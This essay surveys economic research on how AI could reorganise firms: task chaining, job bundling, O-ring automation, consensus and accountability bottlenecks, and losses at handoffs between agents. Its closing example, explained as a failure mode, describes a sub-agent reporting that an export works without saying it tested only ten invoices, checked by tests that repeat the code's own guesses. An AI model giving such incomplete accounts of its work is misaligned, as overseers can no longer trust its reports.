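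Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, predict that firms in some industries will break up. In a headless firm, a customer makes a request through a single interface, a shared protocol turns it into tasks, and specialised agents from competing suppliers carry them out. Klein and Wieczorek founded a company that builds infrastructure for AI agents in businesses, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

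The shared protocol reduces the number of connections. If each of 100 suppliers needed a custom link to every other, someone would have to maintain 4,950 links. With a common standard, 100 are enough. The main remaining cost is verification, or checking the work. For a task that involves k suppliers, Klein and Wieczorek write this cost as

b × k^γ + d × q × k²

where b and d are constants. The first term is the cost of testing each supplier's part separately. If suppliers' work can go through the same reusable tests, γ is below 1 and this cost grows more slowly than the number of suppliers. The second term is the cost of making sure the parts fit together, and q is the fraction of suppliers whose work has to be consistent with someone else's. If γ is 0.5, going from 4 suppliers to 16 doubles the first term but multiplies the second by 16.

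The headless firm is therefore efficient only when tests are reusable and the parts of a task are mostly independent. For any fixed q above zero, the second term eventually dominates as tasks involve more suppliers. Klein and Wieczorek expect the arrangement to work for research, analytics and content, where people can easily review the output, and to fail for financial ledgers and safety-critical control systems. They assume γ is below 1 and leave measuring it to later work.

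A bigger problem is that the formula doesn't depend on who owns the agents. A giant firm could use the same protocol and tests for its own agents. To explain why firms would buy from outsiders, Klein and Wieczorek argue that it matters how quickly knowledge goes out of date. A supplier of legal research can spread the cost of keeping up with new rules over hundreds of clients, while a firm with its own legal agents pays for all of it. They expect AI to favour small specialists in fast-changing fields, such as law, medicine and software, and large firms in stable ones, such as logistics and manufacturing. But Patel uses the same reasoning to argue for large firms, which can spread one training bill over a million copies. The specialist has the advantage only if its clients together have more work for its agents than the largest firm has for its own.

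### How cheap management can get

The cost of managing a large firm may also stop falling at some point. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, considers a manager who spends a fraction c of her time on each worker and can therefore supervise at most 1/c workers. AI reduces this fraction according to

c = f + (c₀ − f)/(1 + aK)

where c₀ is its value without AI, K is the amount of AI capability in the firm, and a is how effectively AI saves the manager's time. The floor, f, is the time per worker that AI cannot save. It represents decisions with serious consequences that nobody can cheaply try out first, such as whether a newspaper should run a contested story.

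The result depends on whether f is zero. In one of Farach's illustrations c₀ is 0.3, so a manager without AI can supervise three people. Enough AI would let her supervise any number if f were zero, but never more than 16 if f were 0.06. In that second case, by the paper's formula for management layers, a firm with 200,000 workers would go from 11 layers to 5, which is much flatter but still far from one chief executive overseeing everything. Farach said in an earlier version that such a floor would leave the main patterns unchanged, but corrected this in September 2026.

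Nobody has measured f. Farach cites a benchmark in which AI models chose the best of several ways to proceed 62% of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, but 21% of the time when that evidence would emerge only after substantial further work. This suggests that some decisions remain hard for AI, but the benchmark doesn't show whether human managers would do better or how much of their time such decisions take.

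Defenders of Patel's view could reply that an automated firm can simply copy the manager. Farach allows for something like this, since the floor is a cost to a firm that can add managers, not a limit on its size. But the copies would have to make consistent decisions, so the firm would again need coordination. If the owners or the law required a person to make the most serious decisions, the firm could not copy that person.

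Farach also cites evidence that American public companies have reduced their management layers after adopting AI. That fits lower internal coordination costs, but a firm with fewer layers is not necessarily larger, and the model leaves out a firm's choice between making something itself and buying it from another firm.

### What would favour one side

None of these works measures how fast costs are falling both inside firms and between them. One reason to expect a larger fall inside firms is that agents with the same owner can share everything they know. Agents with different owners may communicate just as well but have reasons to withhold information. Shahidi and colleagues note, for instance, that a buyer's agent may do so to get a better price. Firms have this advantage only if Patel is right that copies within a firm won't develop conflicting aims, so his claim affects how large firms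 become as well as how well they run.

Control of data could matter just as much. Patel expects firms to depend on private knowledge for their advantage once any firm can copy skilled workers. General Motors could hire engineers as good as Tesla's and still lack Tesla's data from millions of hours of driving. A firm in Tesla's position would be reluctant to let an outside supplier learn from its records, but Klein and Wieczorek expect specialised agents to become good by learning from their clients' emails, contracts and past negotiations. Clients that refuse to share these will have to do more of the work themselves, however easy it becomes to find a supplier.

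Governments may also intervene. In *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history of one possible path, conglomerates grow because the largest companies have the most data on which management practices work. Regulators then break up many of them, more willingly than in the human era because splitting an automated company usually loses less efficiency. The smaller loss would make sense if AI had made it easy to work across firms as well as within them.

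## The view that firms automate by regrouping tasks

Patel's automated firm keeps the roles of engineer, manager and chief executive but fills them all with AI. Demirer and colleagues expect the roles to change. Jobs are divided up as they are partly because skill is expensive and handing work to someone else takes time, and AI affects both. On this view, a firm automates by grouping consecutive tasks that AI can complete from start to finish, then redesigning people's jobs around the remaining work.

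### If tasks were separable

How much the grouping matters depends on whether tasks are separable, meaning that the cost of running the firm is just the sum of the costs of its tasks. Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay work out this case in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*. For each task, the firm compares the cheapest person with the cheapest AI agent, counting both the direct cost and a penalty for risk:

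cost = direct cost + λ × risk

where λ measures how much the firm cares about risk. For an AI agent, risk covers unreliable work, breaches of regulation and damage to the firm's reputation. Suppose a contract review costs $100 from a lawyer and $60 from an AI agent, and the risk penalties are $5 and $50. The lawyer is cheaper, at $105 against $110.

Under separability, a firm's total cost is the sum of the costs of its tasks, and changing how one task is done doesn't change the cost of the others. The total is therefore lowest when each task is done as cheaply as possible. If the cheapest AI agent costs no more than the cheapest person on every task, then a firm that uses only AI has the lowest possible cost, and automating the firm means automating each of its tasks.

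The result is correct, but it depends almost entirely on separability. Banerjee and his co-authors leave out the order of tasks, the way tasks combine into jobs, and any case where doing one task well makes another more valuable. Their cost terms can include coordination only as a cost of a particular task. Similarly, when firms can buy tasks separately, each task has a single market price that does not depend on the worker or the job, as *The Directions of Technical Change* notes, but bundled tasks have no such prices.

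### Running steps together

Demirer and colleagues bring the order of tasks back in. In their model, making a product takes a fixed sequence of steps, all of them necessary. (A step is what the usual models call a task.) The firm has three options for each step:

- manual: a person does it without AI;
- augmented: AI does it and a person checks the result;
- automated: AI does it and goes straight on to the next step, with nobody checking in between.

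A chain is a run of automated steps that ends in an augmented one. One example is a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. She could ask an AI model for a draft report, leave it to find the data and do the analysis, and then check only the report.

Let t be the time she needs to request and check one attempt, and let q₁ to qₙ be the AI's chances of success at the n steps in the chain. If failures are independent and she repeats the request until the report is right, the expected time is

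t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Adding a step to the chain makes failed attempts more common but does not increase t. Giving that step to a person would interrupt the chain, so the firm would have to pay for the manual work and perhaps for another check.

This can make a step worth automating even if a person does it better. The example below uses numbers from the paper, treated here as minutes and applied to the data scientist's three middle steps.

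| Step | By hand | Checking one AI attempt | AI success rate | Expected time with AI, step by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the data | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Build the analysis | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Draft the report | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If she picks the faster option for each step separately, she finds the data and builds the analysis herself and has AI draft the report, which takes 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three steps as a chain, the work takes 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6 minutes. AI is much worse than she is at the analysis, but giving it the analysis along with the other steps cuts the total time by more than half.

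Most of the time she saves comes from having the AI find the data. The AI nearly always finds the right data, but checking this separately would take as long as finding it by hand. She can avoid that check only by letting the AI continue into the analysis. Automating the analysis would not otherwise be worthwhile, since a chain of only the last two steps would take 14.8 minutes, against 10.4 if she did the analysis herself. Demirer and colleagues prove that however large a person's advantage on a step, there are neighbouring steps that would make it more efficient to give that step to AI.

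The example depends on some generous assumptions. The chain succeeds about one time in four, so she has to ask for about four reports. If the AI failed because it misinterpreted the data, it would probably make the same mistake again, and repeating the request would not help much. She also has to be able to tell from the report that the analysis was wrong. That may take longer than checking a report based on her own analysis, although the chain would still take less than the 35.4 minutes if each check took less than about nine. Demirer and colleagues say that chaining is still worthwhile when longer chains take longer to check, if the extra checking takes less time than the added step would by itself.

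### How reliability changes the best arrangement

The same formula shows how quickly human checking could shrink as AI improves. Suppose every step has a success rate of q and one check takes one minute, however long the chain is. A chain of n steps then needs 1/(n × qⁿ) minutes of human time per step. This is smallest when n = −1/ln q, or about 1/(1 − q) when q is near 1.

| Success rate per step | Best chain length | Human minutes per step |
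|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 or 10 steps | 0.29 |
| 99% | about 100 steps | 0.027 |
| 99.9% | about 1,000 steps | 0.0027 |

When AI makes a tenth as many errors, the firm needs about a tenth as much checking, even though the AI's score on a test of single steps has risen only from 90% to 99%. A chain of steps of the best length succeeds only about 37% of the time, which is acceptable in the model because running the AI again is free and a failed attempt does no harm. If attempts were expensive, or a mistake could reach a customer, shorter chains would be better.

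Improvements in AI can also have little effect at first and a large effect later. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two steps that take 14 minutes by hand. The AI's success rate is α on the easy step and α¹¹ on the hard step. When α is below 0.5, the firm uses no AI. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, it uses AI for the easy step alone, which cuts the total time to 10.3 minutes. Above 0.92, it chains both steps and the time falls toward 4 minutes, so most of the possible saving comes from the last 0.08 of improvement.

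Most industries may be changing slowly because AI agents make too many mistakes to complete long chains of tasks. Imas and colleagues instead attribute the slow change to weak coordination. If mistakes are the reason, ordinary progress in reliability could be enough to cause a sudden reorganisation.

### Why the order of steps matters

In another of the paper's examples, two firms have the same four steps in different orders. Two of the steps are hard for AI and take six minutes each by hand. The two easier steps each take eight minutes by hand, or six to check if AI does them, and AI succeeds 70% of the time. If easy and hard steps alternate, doing everything by hand is fastest and takes 28 minutes. If the two easy steps are next to each other, the firm can chain them, which takes 6/(0.7 × 0.7) = 12.2 minutes instead of 16 and reduces the total to 24.2. Both firms would get the same score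 on a measure of how many steps AI could do.

Demirer and colleagues summarise the arrangement in a fragmentation index. When every check costs the same and no step is quicker by hand than one check, the order of the steps affects the index only through the sum

q₁q₂ + q₂q₃ + … + qₘ₋₁qₘ

taken over the m steps of the workflow. A larger sum means less fragmentation. With success rates of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 in that order, the sum is 1.17. If high and low rates alternate, it is 0.81. The index follows the lowest achievable cost only loosely, since under these conditions it can be anywhere from a quarter of that cost to a quarter above it.

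In *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs*, Burnham compares teaching and tutoring, which involve similar work. A lecturer prepares material in advance, so AI could take over a long stretch of the work. But a tutor responds to the student all the time, which leaves few places where AI could do two steps in a row without her.

### Evidence on chaining

Demirer and colleagues tested the model on 872 American occupations containing about 18,000 tasks. They used people's ratings of which tasks AI could speed up, and records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude to see which tasks people actually used AI for. No official source lists the order of an occupation's tasks, so they had a language model, GPT-5-mini, put them in order. An earlier version of the paper gives the size of the effects:

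- Tasks done with AI come in runs that average 1.45 tasks, clearly longer than in 1,000 random reorderings.
- A task is about 12 percentage points more likely to involve AI if the task just before it does, and likewise for the task just after. The figure falls to 4 or 5 points when the comparison is between similar tasks in different occupations. Tasks two places away make no clear difference in that comparison.
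- Among occupations with the same share of tasks suited to AI, an increase of 0.1 in fragmentation goes with a share of AI-executed tasks that is 1.4 to 2.3 points lower. In an occupation with 20 tasks, 0.1 means that the potential chains break into two more pieces. With a stricter definition of what AI can do, this effect is no longer clear.

The fragmentation measure distinguishes between some occupations with the same exposure to AI. Supervisors of firefighters, sales engineers and history teachers each have 25 tasks, 32% of them suited to AI, but people use AI for a larger share of the tasks in the occupations where the suitable tasks are closer together.

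The language model may have put similar tasks side by side, which could produce a neighbour effect because AI tends to be good or bad at similar tasks together. The October 2026 version of the paper partly addresses this concern with business processes that practitioners had documented in the order they perform them. AI use clusters in consecutive steps there too, and is less common when the suitable steps are scattered. But similar tasks may also be neighbours in real work, so some of the neighbour effect could still reflect similarity rather than savings from chaining.

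The data also can't show whether anyone checked the work between steps, because the tests treat augmented and automated tasks alike. The tests show that AI use is clustered, which is weaker than showing that firms have removed checks. An average run of 1.45 tasks means more than half of the runs were a single task. But the conversations date from 2025 or earlier, and agents can now do far more in one go. Codex's single-prompt bug fixes at OpenAI were already chains of four steps.

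### Redrawing jobs

So far the firm has kept its workers' jobs fixed, but over a longer period it can regroup tasks into different jobs. Demirer and colleagues assume that a worker's pay rises with all the skills the job requires, and that she earns that pay even while doing simple tasks. Their example is a professor who wipes the board at a professor's wage. The university could pay someone less to do it, but finding that person and explaining what to wipe in the middle of a lecture would cost more than it saved.

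The cost of one job is

(sum of the skills it needs) × (time spent working + time spent handing the work on)

Broad jobs are expensive because they require more skill, and narrow ones because handoffs take time. An earlier version of the paper gives an example with two steps. The first needs a skill of 2 and takes four hours, the second needs a skill of 4 and takes two hours, and splitting them between two workers adds a five-hour handoff to the first worker's time. One worker doing both steps would cost (2 + 4) × (4 + 2) = 36, while two specialists would cost 2 × (4 + 5) + 4 × 2 = 26, so the firm splits the work. If AI reduces each step to a skill of 2 and two hours, one worker costs (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 16 and two cost 2 × (2 + 5) + 2 × 2 = 18, so the firm merges the jobs.

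However, if AI also shortened the handoff from five hours to less than four, two workers would again be cheaper. Demirer and colleagues therefore do not predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that AI could lead firms to regroup tasks without automating any of them, just by reducing the context that people lose when work changes hands. He also finds that gradual improvements in technology can substantially change what a job contains, even though moving the boundary itself saves the firm very little. If a job's boundary is already close to where costs are lowest, moving it a bit further hardly changes them. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) applies this reasoning to job postings on an online marketplace, where the tasks a client asks one freelancer to do show where the client has drawn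 the boundary.

Half of the trade-off nearly disappears for AI workers, because a firm doesn't have to pay extra salary for a copy that has two skills instead of one. In this economic model, an AI worker should therefore do as much of the sequence as it can, which is another reason an automated firm might need less division of labour than a human one.

### Which bundles split

In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) model what happens when AI can do only part of a job. Each job in the model has two tasks. AI can either help a person with one of them or do it independently and leave the person with the other. The outcome depends on how much it costs to separate the tasks.

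In a weak bundle, the firm can separate the tasks at little cost, so AI takes over one task and the worker's job becomes narrower. Whether this reduces employment depends on demand. Suppose a job has two tasks that each take half the day. Once AI does one of them, each worker can handle twice as many cases. The firm then needs as many workers as before if lower prices lead customers to buy twice as much, but 40% fewer if they buy only 20% more.

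In a strong bundle, the firm cannot reassign one task without the other. AI makes the worker better at the job without removing her from it, and she keeps more of the revenue. A summary of a talk from Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance gives three reasons tasks can be bundled this way: the actions must be coordinated, knowledge gained in one task helps with another, or the employer can measure only the tasks' combined results. Its example is radiologists, who talk to patients, consult with surgeons and decide hard cases as well as reading scans. They are still among the best-paid specialists and hiring is at record levels, although Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, warned in 2016 that AI would displace them.

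Radiology fits the theory, although regulation and growing demand for scans could also explain why the job has lasted. To predict whether a job will last, researchers would need to measure the cost of splitting it before AI can do part of it.

A strong bundle may also protect one worker at the expense of another. Gans notes that a senior job can survive intact while the junior role that used to do the automated task disappears. The protection also depends on AI being able to do only part of the bundle. Once one AI system can do all of it, the firm could replace the whole job without splitting it, so the cost of splitting no longer matters. Strong bundles are therefore a better reason to expect fewer partly automated jobs than to think automated firms are impossible.

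### When the quality of tasks multiplies

In Kremer's O-ring model, one bad step can ruin the product. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, start from the same idea but let workers shift their time between tasks. In their model, the qualities of the tasks multiply together, and each worker has a fixed amount of time. If a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better.

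Suppose a worker divides nine hours equally among three tasks. The quality of each task equals the hours she spends on it, and her output is the product of the three qualities, 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. If a machine takes over one task and does it at a quality of only 2, she can spend four and a half hours on each of the other two. Output rises to 2 × 4.5 × 4.5 = 40.5, even though the machine does its task worse than she did.

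In the case with a better machine, of quality 5, each machine costs as much as 85 units of output, and the calculation excludes the worker's pay.

| Tasks automated | Output | Change in output minus cost of machines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | – |
| 1 | 101 | −11 |
| 2 | 225 | +28 |
| 3 | 125 | −157 |

Automating two tasks together can make money even when automating either one alone loses money, because the second machine multiplies the effect of the first. A firm that tests one task at a time would then reject both machines. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that firms may have to automate several tasks together and may do so suddenly, even when the machines improve smoothly.

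The worker now spends all nine hours on the third task and reaches a quality of 9, so replacing her with a machine of quality 5 would cut output from 225 to 125. The firm would do so only if her wage were worth more than the 100 units lost plus the cost of the machine. Her time has also become more valuable, because an extra hour now adds 25 units, compared with about 10 before the other two tasks were automated. Gans and Goldfarb use this to explain how partial automation can raise workers' income. They argue that indices based on the average exposure of a job's tasks will overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other in this way.

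Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, similarly find that when AI takes over one task in a job, the remaining tasks become more important. Whether a worker gains depends on how good she is at those remaining tasks. Freund and Mann estimate that moderate exposure to AI benefits workers on average.

The last human tasks in a firm could therefore be much harder to automate than the first ones. How much harder depends on how far extra time improves quality. In the illustration, quality rises with time without limit, which is unrealistic. With diminishing returns, the last worker would have a smaller advantage. An AI system could also spend more time on the final task. Since its hours are cheap, the relevant comparison is between the best work AI can do with plenty of time and the best work of a person who has nothing else to do.

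### When partial automation is cheapest

Even a single task may not be worth automating completely. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, argue that the last part of a task is often disproportionately expensive to automate. More data, more computing power and larger models improve AI performance with diminishing returns, so nearly perfect accuracy can cost much more than good accuracy. A firm should stop improving its system when further accuracy would cost more than the labour it saves, and let people do the rest.

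Suppose a firm pays people $100,000 a year for a task. A system that does 80% of the work costs $20,000 a year, and one that does all of it costs $200,000. After its cost, the partial system saves the firm $60,000 a year, while the complete one loses $100,000. If a hundred firms shared the cost of either system equally, the partial one would save each firm $79,800 and the complete one $98,000, so full automation would be the better choice even though the technology hadn't changed.

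Li and colleagues estimated these costs for computer vision, or AI that interprets images. They identified 420 tasks in 263 occupations that involve computer vision, and surveyed 3,778 workers and experts about how accurate the work has to be. To estimate the labour saved, they measured how much uncertainty the AI removes and how much it leaves for people to resolve. They found that firms acting separately would automate work worth about 11% of the pay for these tasks, mostly through partial automation. If one service were shared across the economy, that figure would be much larger, and systems would typically do most of each task they are used for.

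Li and colleagues conclude that people and AI will often share tasks permanently. Their evidence is stronger for firms that must build or adapt their own systems than for those that rent a general model. Renting and Patel's firm of copies are both closer to their shared case.

Their reasoning also treats each task separately. If a person has to finish 5% of every task, AI can't do several tasks in a row. Making AI accurate enough to remove that person might cost more than it saves on that one task, but still be worthwhile because AI could then do more tasks in a row. Combining the two models would therefore strengthen the case for fully automating tasks in the middle of a sequence. Partial automation would remain more attractive at the end, where somebody checks the work anyway.

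### How far tasks depend on one another

Different kinds of dependence between tasks can speed up or delay a firm's automation. In the chaining model, dependence can only bring automation forward. A step that AI does more cheaply by itself stays with AI, because the firm can always run it as a chain of one, and some steps that people do better go to AI as well. With O-ring production, it may be worth using a machine early on even if it is worse than the worker, but the last task takes longer to automate. Strong bundles delay automation until AI can do every task in them. Anyone who thinks that firms are much harder to automate than tasks has to say which kind of dependence is most common.

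The chaining model also rules out an automated firm by assumption, since a person has to check the end of every chain. The closest it allows is a single long chain with one person at the end. By Gans and Goldfarb's reasoning, that person would be hard to replace because she could spend all her time on the check. But the assumption need not hold. The engineers at OpenAI handed most of their code review to AI when they could no longer keep up. If AI can check work as well as it produces it, the firm can replace the last person too, except for any checks that the owners or the law require a person to do.

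Much of the work in a firm is not a sequence, which is a harder problem for the chaining model. An invoice can go through five steps in order, and an AI system could handle all of them. But in the software company from the earlier example, sales and development depend on each other, and there is no final step at which someone could check both. One agent could do both jobs if the company were small enough. In a larger company, several agents would have to keep adjusting to each other, and the model cannot represent the effort this takes.

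## The view that agreement and authority hold firms back

When the software company's salesperson promises a feature the developers think is a mistake, someone has to decide between them. Some writers think such decisions take up much of the working week in a large organisation and will stay slow however cheap the rest of the work becomes. *The Consensus Bottleneck*, an essay in the newsletter of the economists Fradkin and Benzell, makes this argument most fully.

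### What meetings are for

The essay starts from the fact that employees of large firms spend much of their time in meetings. Meetings exist so that people with a stake in a question can gather the relevant facts, judge them and agree on what to do next. If AI wrote all of a company's software, people there would still meet to decide what the software should do, how much to spend on marketing and what to pay the staff. Many of these people can also block a decision. Even replacing the AI model behind a single feature requires many people to agree, so code that takes a day to write and release may take months to reach customers.

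*AI Doesn't Have a Coding Problem. Enterprises Have a Permission Problem* (2026) gives the example of a feature that needs four hours of engineering and four weeks of coordination. If four weeks is 160 working hours, AI that did the engineering instantly would shorten the project by about 2%, while halving the coordination would shorten it by about 49%.

A large experiment reported in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is consistent with this view. It studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms in 2023 and 2024, half of whom received Microsoft's Copilot assistant at random. Regular use cut the time people spent on email by 31%, or 3.6 hours a week, but did not significantly change their time in meetings, although they used Copilot most in meetings. Dillon and colleagues point out that a worker can change how she handles email by herself but needs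 her colleagues' cooperation to change a meeting. The typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot, and the tool could summarise a meeting but not replace it. Another explanation, suggested in *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), is that summaries make meetings more useful, so people move more work into them.

A reader of *The Consensus Bottleneck* objected that meetings are more often for sharing information than for making decisions, and that AI assistants could share it among themselves. An opinion column in Fortune (2026) similarly predicts that AI will put pressure on the layers of management that gather information, prepare it for meetings and pass decisions down. If they are right, the consensus argument applies only to meetings where somebody might say no. None of these works measures how many meetings are of that kind.

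The essay accepts that nothing fundamental prevents AI from making a firm's decisions. One obstacle is that AI isn't accurate enough about what people want, and another is that the people in charge may not let it decide. Better models would help with the first problem but not necessarily with the second.

### Conflicting interests

Suppose the software company has two owners, one who wants dividends now and one who wants to reinvest everything. An AI system that could perfectly predict what each of them wanted would predict that they disagree. It could suggest a compromise and work out its consequences, but the owners would still have to accept it. AI may get better at knowing what people want, but that would not resolve a conflict between two people's wants, which is not caused by a limitation of AI.

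Most disputes in a large firm are between employees, over budgets, staff and whose project goes first, and the firm can change who decides them. *Decision-Making by Consensus Doesn't Work in the AI Era* (Rosenthal and Zuckerman, 2026) urges companies to adopt faster arrangements, because consensus delays decisions and filters information through too many layers. A chief executive could give one manager the final say, but the people who would lose their veto often have enough influence to stop the change. Some vetoes are also worth keeping, since having to satisfy the lawyers and the support staff may improve a proposal.

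### Holding someone responsible

*What Bottlenecks Know* points out that a manager who approves a piece of work usually notices when it is badly specified or when the next department can't absorb it, and is also accountable for the result. A firm that removes her to speed things up loses both the check and the accountability, often without having planned for it.

AI can take over noticing problems if it checks work well enough. Accountability is harder to transfer. A manager who signs off on work knows that the firm can dismiss her and a court can fine her. Switching off an AI model after a costly mistake compensates nobody, and it isn't clear that the prospect of being switched off would make the model more careful.

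But the person accountable for the work doesn't have to approve each piece of it. The company can accept liability for whatever its AI does, and its owners can buy insurance. Whether customers and courts will accept that probably depends on how much harm a mistake could do. *The Convergence Problem* predicts that adoption will vary with the rules on liability, so that back-office work may be automated quickly while regulated decisions hardly change. People could change the rules on who is responsible, though they may have good reasons to keep a person accountable when the stakes are high.

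### Knowledge that nobody has written down

In 1985, engineers at Matsushita were trying to build a home bread-making machine, but the dough kept baking unevenly. They compared X-rays of its loaves and a baker's, but that didn't help. *Transformative AI and Firms*, by Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, retells how software developer Ikuko Tanaka apprenticed for months with a hotel's head baker and noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. Building that motion into the machine took another year.

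Older kinds of automation needed someone like Tanaka because a programmer had to state the rules before a machine could follow them. AI models learn from examples, so they can acquire a skill that nobody can describe. Copies of the model then have the skill too, without an apprenticeship.

The model still needs the examples, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe how firms are getting them from scanned archives, sales records, and transcripts of skilled people at work. A shopkeeper used to know better than any distant executive how loyal a customer was to peppermint ice cream, but they think Walmart's sales data can now give the executive the advantage. *Context Engineering* argues, however, that the hard part is deciding what information the AI needs. A sales team may know, for example, that one client threatens to leave before every renewal and never does, but nobody records this because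 they don't think of it as information.

Unwritten knowledge does limit AI, but the limit is shrinking, and how fast it shrinks depends partly on the people who have the knowledge. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, the manager of a café in a chain puts effort into learning local tastes because the knowledge is worth something to her. If she also owns the ovens, she could still make money from that knowledge if she fell out with head office. When AI lets head office copy what she knows, there is less reason to leave her in control, and she may have less reason to learn it. An employee who expects AI to replace her has a similar reason not to explain how she does her job.

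### Legal powers

A firm also has to sign contracts, hire people and hold a bank account. It can do these things because the law treats it as a person, but someone has to act for it. Software can already do this for routine contracts, as when an online shop accepts an order without an employee. But Delaware's corporation law, which governs many large American companies, requires every director to be a human being, and Britain's Companies Act requires at least one human director. Banks generally have to identify the people who own or control a company before opening an account for it.

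A legislature could change these rules, but improvements in AI will not. The rules still allow an automated firm, since it can have human owners and directors. They would slow such a firm down only if its directors had to review many decisions themselves, because their reading speed would then limit how fast it could act.

### What happened with computers

Economists have seen firms buy powerful technology before and gain little from it. *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2002) tests the idea that computers pay off mainly in firms that also reorganise. It reports that computers, reorganisation, and new products and services reinforce one another.

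According to the working-paper version, they surveyed personnel managers at about 400 large American firms in 1995 and 1996. They scored each firm on how much it relied on teams and how much its workers set their own pace and methods, then combined the scores with data on the firm's computers, staff, capital and output from 1987 to 1994. The table compares the output of firms in the same industry that had similar amounts of labour and capital.

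| | Less authority for workers and teams | More authority for workers and teams |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer computers | baseline | +0.4% |
| More computers | +0.2% | +6.9% |

These estimates have standard errors of about two percentage points, so neither computers nor reorganisation made a detectable difference on its own. Skills mattered in a similar way. Firms with many computers and highly skilled workers produced about 4% more than firms with little of either, but firms with only one produced about 3% less.

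Firms that had only skilled workers or only computers did worse than firms with neither. They should have done better if well-run firms just do more of everything. It is harder to answer the objection that the survey measured each firm's organisation only once, so it doesn't show what happened when a firm changed.

*Beyond Computation*, by Brynjolfsson and Hitt, describes a case that shows this. A medical products manufacturer, which they call MacroMed, bought flexible computer-controlled machines so that it could offer more variety. It also abolished piece rates and let workers schedule the machines. The results were disappointing because workers kept to the old rule that a productive machine never stops to change products. The new machines were so flexible that the workers got them to run much like the old ones.

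This evidence makes it plausible that a firm could buy excellent AI and gain little for years. In another study that Brynjolfsson and Hitt summarise, the measured benefits of computers roughly equalled their costs over one year but were two to eight times larger over longer periods, perhaps because reorganising takes time. The evidence is a weaker guide to what kind of reorganisation AI needs, because firms benefited from computers where they gave workers more authority, while Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to move decisions to head office.

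The evidence also can't show that an automated firm would face the same delay, because every firm in the study was staffed by people. A firm can give all its AI workers new instructions at once, but that might not rid it of old habits. Codex copied bad patterns from existing code, much as MacroMed's workers carried over their old rule.

### New firms with fewer people to persuade

MacroMed solved its problem by putting the machines in a new plant with a handpicked group of young employees who knew little about the old way of working. Productivity rose so much that management had the windows painted black to keep competitors from looking in.

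*The Consensus Bottleneck* ends by making a similar prediction about AI, that existing firms will probably keep their consensus culture but new firms will take over many of their functions. These new firms might send AI agents to meetings in place of managers, replace employees with agents, or let individual managers decide more alone. They would win by acting sooner. Requiring fewer approvals would also let more proposals through. If ten managers each independently approve 90% of proposals, only about 35% pass, as with the ten steps in Kremer's model, compared with 81% for two managers. Some of the extra proposals will be bad, but a firm that can try them cheaply and drop the failures may still do better overall.

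The advantage could grow as AI improves. Crosa observes in a personal note that getting a person to agree to a decision costs about as much as it ever did, while getting a model to follow one keeps getting cheaper. Chatterji and colleagues add that an established firm has to take capable people away from work that earns money now to redesign its processes, whereas a new firm has no old processes to redesign. On this argument, the need for agreement protects existing firms only until such competitors reach their markets, and the pace at which existing firms reform matters much less.

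How soon that happens is uncertain. Chatterji and colleagues note that large companies may have better access to computing power and closer relationships with AI developers. An established company can also build the new organisation itself, as MacroMed did, if its managers let the new unit work by different rules.

New firms would also still have to deal with people outside the firm. A start-up that sells software to hospitals can write it in a day, but each hospital's doctors, lawyers and purchasing managers still have to agree to buy it. The four weeks of coordination then happen within the hospital instead of the start-up. Start-ups that sell to individuals avoid this, so they should be able to displace existing firms sooner.

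Regulators are another source of delay. A new bank or drug company needs permissions that existing ones already have. In these industries AI-run entrants may put little pressure on existing firms for years, unless regulators change what they require or use AI to decide faster.

The owners of a new firm are still human. A founder who owns the whole company has nobody to negotiate with, which is a large part of the new firm's advantage. If she brings in investors to pay for computing power, they may want board seats and a say over big decisions, and she will have to persuade them. Even a sole owner has to decide what she wants the firm to do and check whether it is doing it. The case for new firms also rests on the assumption that AI workers will have no conflicting aims of their own, which Patel assumes about his firm of copies.

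## What is lost when agents hand tasks to one another

Even if AI workers had no conflicting aims, they would still have to pass work to each other. In tests so far, agents lose a lot at these handoffs. Sometimes the sender leaves something out, and sometimes two agents make incompatible decisions after they have started work. Patel expects almost nothing to go missing in handoffs between AI workers, and Imas and colleagues also think that copies of one model could hand over their work without losing anything.

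### One request, step by step

Suppose a client asks the software company for a way to export its invoices to a spreadsheet. In the third of five emails, the client mentions that its accounting program accepts only amounts in the German style, with a comma before the cents. An orchestrator has read access to the emails and can assign work to three sub-agents. Delegating the job takes eight steps, and information can be lost at each one.

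1. Splitting the goal. The orchestrator creates three tasks: code that builds the file, a page with a download button, and a help article. All three depend on the file's layout, but none of them includes deciding what it should be.
2. Choosing who does what. The orchestrator gives the file code to a sub-agent that can't open attachments and so can't look at the client's sample file.
3. Writing the instructions. The orchestrator asks for "a spreadsheet of all invoices" and forgets the comma.
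4. Passing on context. It condenses the emails into one paragraph, which omits the client's remark that cancelled invoices should not appear.
5. Doing the work. The sub-agent writing the code has to decide whether "total" includes tax, and decides that it does. The one writing the help article assumes that it doesn't.
6. Returning the result. The first sub-agent reports that the export works, but not that it tried only ten invoices.
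7. Checking. The orchestrator runs the sub-agent's own tests, which pass because they contain the same guesses as the code.
8. Merging. The page expects one file per month and the code produces one per year. The two changes are in different parts of the codebase, so they combine without any warning, and the button doesn't work.

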